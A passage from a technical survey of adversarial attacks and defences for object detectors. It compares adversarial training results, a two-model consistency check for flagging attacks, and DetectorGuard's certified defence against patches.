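Here $L_{\text{det}}$ is the usual training loss, which covers both the classes and the positions of the boxes.

Earlier researchers had started from a backbone pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs and used adversarial examples only for the detection stage. Li and colleagues started from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector on adversarial examples, with a learning rate ten times smaller for the backbone than for the rest, so that the backbone would keep its robustness.

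They tested the detectors on COCO with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255. The gradients came from the protected detector itself, so this was an adaptive test. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with PGD attacking the class predictions:

| Detector and backbone | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2% | 18.6% |
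| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | Adversarial, robust backbone | 55.4% | 32.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, redesigned | Adversarial, robust backbone | 56.5% | 33.3% |
| FCOS, redesigned | Adversarial, robust backbone | 55.0% | 33.3% |
| DN-DETR, redesigned | Adversarial, robust backbone | 53.0% | 32.8% |

FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, and DN-DETR is a version of DETR that trains faster. For the redesigned detectors, Li and colleagues added layers to ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional backbone, and made the heads smaller. They presented the results as a new state of the art.

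Making Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 robust lowered its clean mAP by 12.9 points, about a fifth of its score. The redesigned version, which uses ConvNeXt-T, scores 5.7 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 detector. The actual loss from robustness is probably larger, because ConvNeXt-T would probably have scored higher than ResNet-50 with ordinary training too. Even the redesigned detectors lose about 40% of their clean score under attack. For FCOS and DN-DETR, attacking classes and box positions together was slightly stronger and reduced their scores to 31.9% and 31.7%.

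The backbone mattered much more than the rest of the detector. Three very different designs with the same ResNet-50 scored between 25.2% and 27.7% under attack, while changing only Faster R-CNN's backbone raised its score by 6.9 points. On PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8/255, Li and colleagues also froze the robust backbone and trained only the other layers. Faster R-CNN still scored 30.0% under attack, close to the 32.2% it reached when the backbone was trained too. Robust features learned from classifying photographs thus carry over to detection, much as attacks on those features do.

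Under attack, the three ResNet-50 detectors still scored only 5% to 7% on small objects, averaged over IoU thresholds. Most of the errors the attack caused were missed objects and false boxes in the background.

*PBCAT* (2025), a method for training detectors to resist patches as well, also requires a robust backbone. It reports that training on COCO takes 26 to 34 hours with ordinary adversarial training and 38 to 48 hours with its own method. These times exclude adversarial training of the backbone, which defenders can skip by downloading a published robust one.

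A defender still has to choose which attacks to train against. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training usually depends on a particular attack, budget and loss, and may not carry over to others. A detector trained on faint changes to the whole image could therefore fail when someone holds up a printed patch.

### A generator as a training partner

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the inner maximisation runs PGD for many steps before each weight update. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a perturbation generator could supply the adversarial examples in a single pass instead, but they don't report training a classifier this way.

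The generator would have to keep learning. If its weights stayed fixed, the detector could change the signs of its own weights until that one perturbation stopped working, as the four-pixel detector did at the start of this section. If both networks learn in turn, the generator can adapt, but training may cycle as the detector switches between two equally fragile solutions.

The amortisation gap causes a subtler problem for adversarial training, which is supposed to lower the detector's loss under the worst perturbation. A generator supplies only the worst perturbation it can find. If the true worst case has a loss of 5 and the generator reaches only 2, the optimiser lowers the loss on the generator's weaker perturbation. A gap that hardly matters to someone hiding a single face could therefore leave a detector with weaknesses that training never addressed.

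Adversarial training can also be made faster without a generator. Li and colleagues used FreeAT, which repeats each batch of images four times and uses every backward pass to update both the detector's weights and the perturbation. This gave robustness comparable to full PGD training, which took 20 times as long. A generator would have to beat FreeAT, rather than PGD, to be worth the extra network.

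### Comparing two models' answers

Another group of defences aims to flag the detector's failures rather than prevent them. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) run an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, on the same image. The two models should mostly agree on a clean image, so disagreement suggests an attack.

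A box and an outlined object match if they have the same class and an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. If the two models output $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ objects and $M$ pairs match, the consistency score simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

With 10 boxes, 8 outlined objects and 7 matches, $C = 14/18 = 0.78$. The system flags the image if $C$ falls below a chosen threshold. It needs no adversarial training and leaves both models unchanged.

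Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving scenes, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. The AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones was above 85% for every pair and above 95% for most.

The pairs of models that best detected attacked images, with an AUROC of 99.9%, had similar designs and backbones, even though such models share failures. An attack on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 cut its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18, and the same images cut a segmentation model with ResNet-50 from 19.8 to 1.5. A Faster R-CNN with the transformer backbone Swin fell less, from 31.8 to 17.0. Attacked images were easier to pick out with the two ResNet-50 models because each reported a different set of objects that were not there, and because the two agreed more closely on clean images.

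Those attacks targeted only one of the two models. Chen and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One raised the losses of both models together, and the other also rewarded similar proposals from the two:

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Mean consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with a reward for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

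The last attack left both models almost useless and made them agree on about half their output. But the AUROC fell only to 0.95, so the defence held up better than most. Chen and colleagues note that a better loss function might do more damage.

Judging by the clean scores, however, this test paired a detector that has a PVT transformer backbone with a segmentation model that has a ResNet-50 backbone, which is not one of the recommended pairs with matching backbones. Matching backbones could make an adaptive attack easier, because one change to the features would push both models in the same direction. The 99.9% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the second model.

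The score also misses errors that both models share. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attacker then hides one pedestrian from both. Each model now detects the same nine objects, so $C$ is exactly 1. The attacks in the paper raise the models' whole loss, which produces many errors and much disagreement. A perturbation generator trained through both models to suppress only pedestrians would be a harder test, and a more realistic one for a car.

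At 30 frames per second, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames would cause 18 false alarms a minute unless the system combined evidence over time.

Chen and colleagues also compared their system with RobustDet, which they rebuilt for Faster R-CNN. RobustDet lowered mAP on clean images from 30.2 to 19.8, and its mAP under attack was 6.2. The paper reports a "detection rate" of 19% for RobustDet and 99.9% for Chen and colleagues' system, but the two rates aren't comparable. RobustDet's is the share of images where the detector still gave mostly correct answers, while the other is the share where the system flagged an attack, which doesn't by itself locate objects such as pedestrians.

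### A guarantee against hidden objects

DetectorGuard, the defence of Xiang and Mittal, also compares two models, but it limits how far an attacker can move the second one. It covers attacks in which a single patch hides an object. An ordinary detector draws the boxes, while a second network marks the places where there seems to be some object, of whatever class. The system then works as follows:

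1. Erase every marked region that one of the detector's boxes covers.
2. Look for clusters among the marks that remain.
3. If there is a cluster, raise an alert, because something seems to be there that the detector missed. Otherwise, output the detector's boxes.

If the second network misses an object that the detector found, DetectorGuard keeps the detector's output. It therefore loses little performance on clean images, even though the second network is much less accurate than the detector.

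The guarantee depends on how the second network adds up evidence. Its receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, so a small patch affects few of its features. The network also replaces negative evidence with zero before adding. Suppose eight positions on a dog each contribute 5 points, and the network marks an object if the total exceeds 25. A patch that reaches two positions can at worst reduce them to zero, leaving 30, so the dog stays marked. If the patch reaches four positions, the total could fall to 20 and the guarantee no longer holds. If negative evidence were counted, a patch could stop the network from marking the dog by setting a single position to −1,000.

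Xiang and Mittal repeat this worst-case calculation for every possible position of the patch. If a cluster of marks survives at every position, they certify the object. DetectorGuard will then detect at least part of it or raise an alert, whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows. The proof covers adaptive attacks, so they need no separate test.

The table gives the share of objects certified against a 32 × 32 pixel patch on 500 images from each dataset, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. The patch covers about 0.6% of a 416 × 416 image from PASCAL VOC or COCO.

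| Dataset | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object | False alerts on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

Clean average precision fell by less than one point on all three datasets, for example from 73.6% to 73.4% on COCO. The second network roughly doubles the running time on one graphics card, but the two networks can run in parallel on two cards.

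The certified shares are low, but an attacker may not be able to hide an uncertified object. The calculation assumes the worst case for every feature the patch touches, which a real patch may not achieve. Small objects also lower the shares. Xiang and Mittal found that more than 44% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, and that large objects are certified much more often. About 60% of the dogs in PASCAL VOC are safe from a nearby patch.

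The proof does not cover the perturbations most generators produce. A faint change to the whole image affects every feature of the second network, leaving no unaffected evidence to count. *LipSSD* describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage, and Li and colleagues write that those against whole-image changes work only for tiny perturbations.

A perturbation generator could still help measure DetectorGuard if it produced patches. At the settings behind the COCO figures, the system finds 60% of objects in clean images and certifies 10.1% against a distant patch. The share that is safe lies between these two figures. An attacker could train a patch generator through both networks, using the second network's scores from before the thresholding and clustering steps, which block the gradient. Each object the generator hid without raising an alert would lower the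 upper bound on the safe share. Only a better proof could raise the lower bound.
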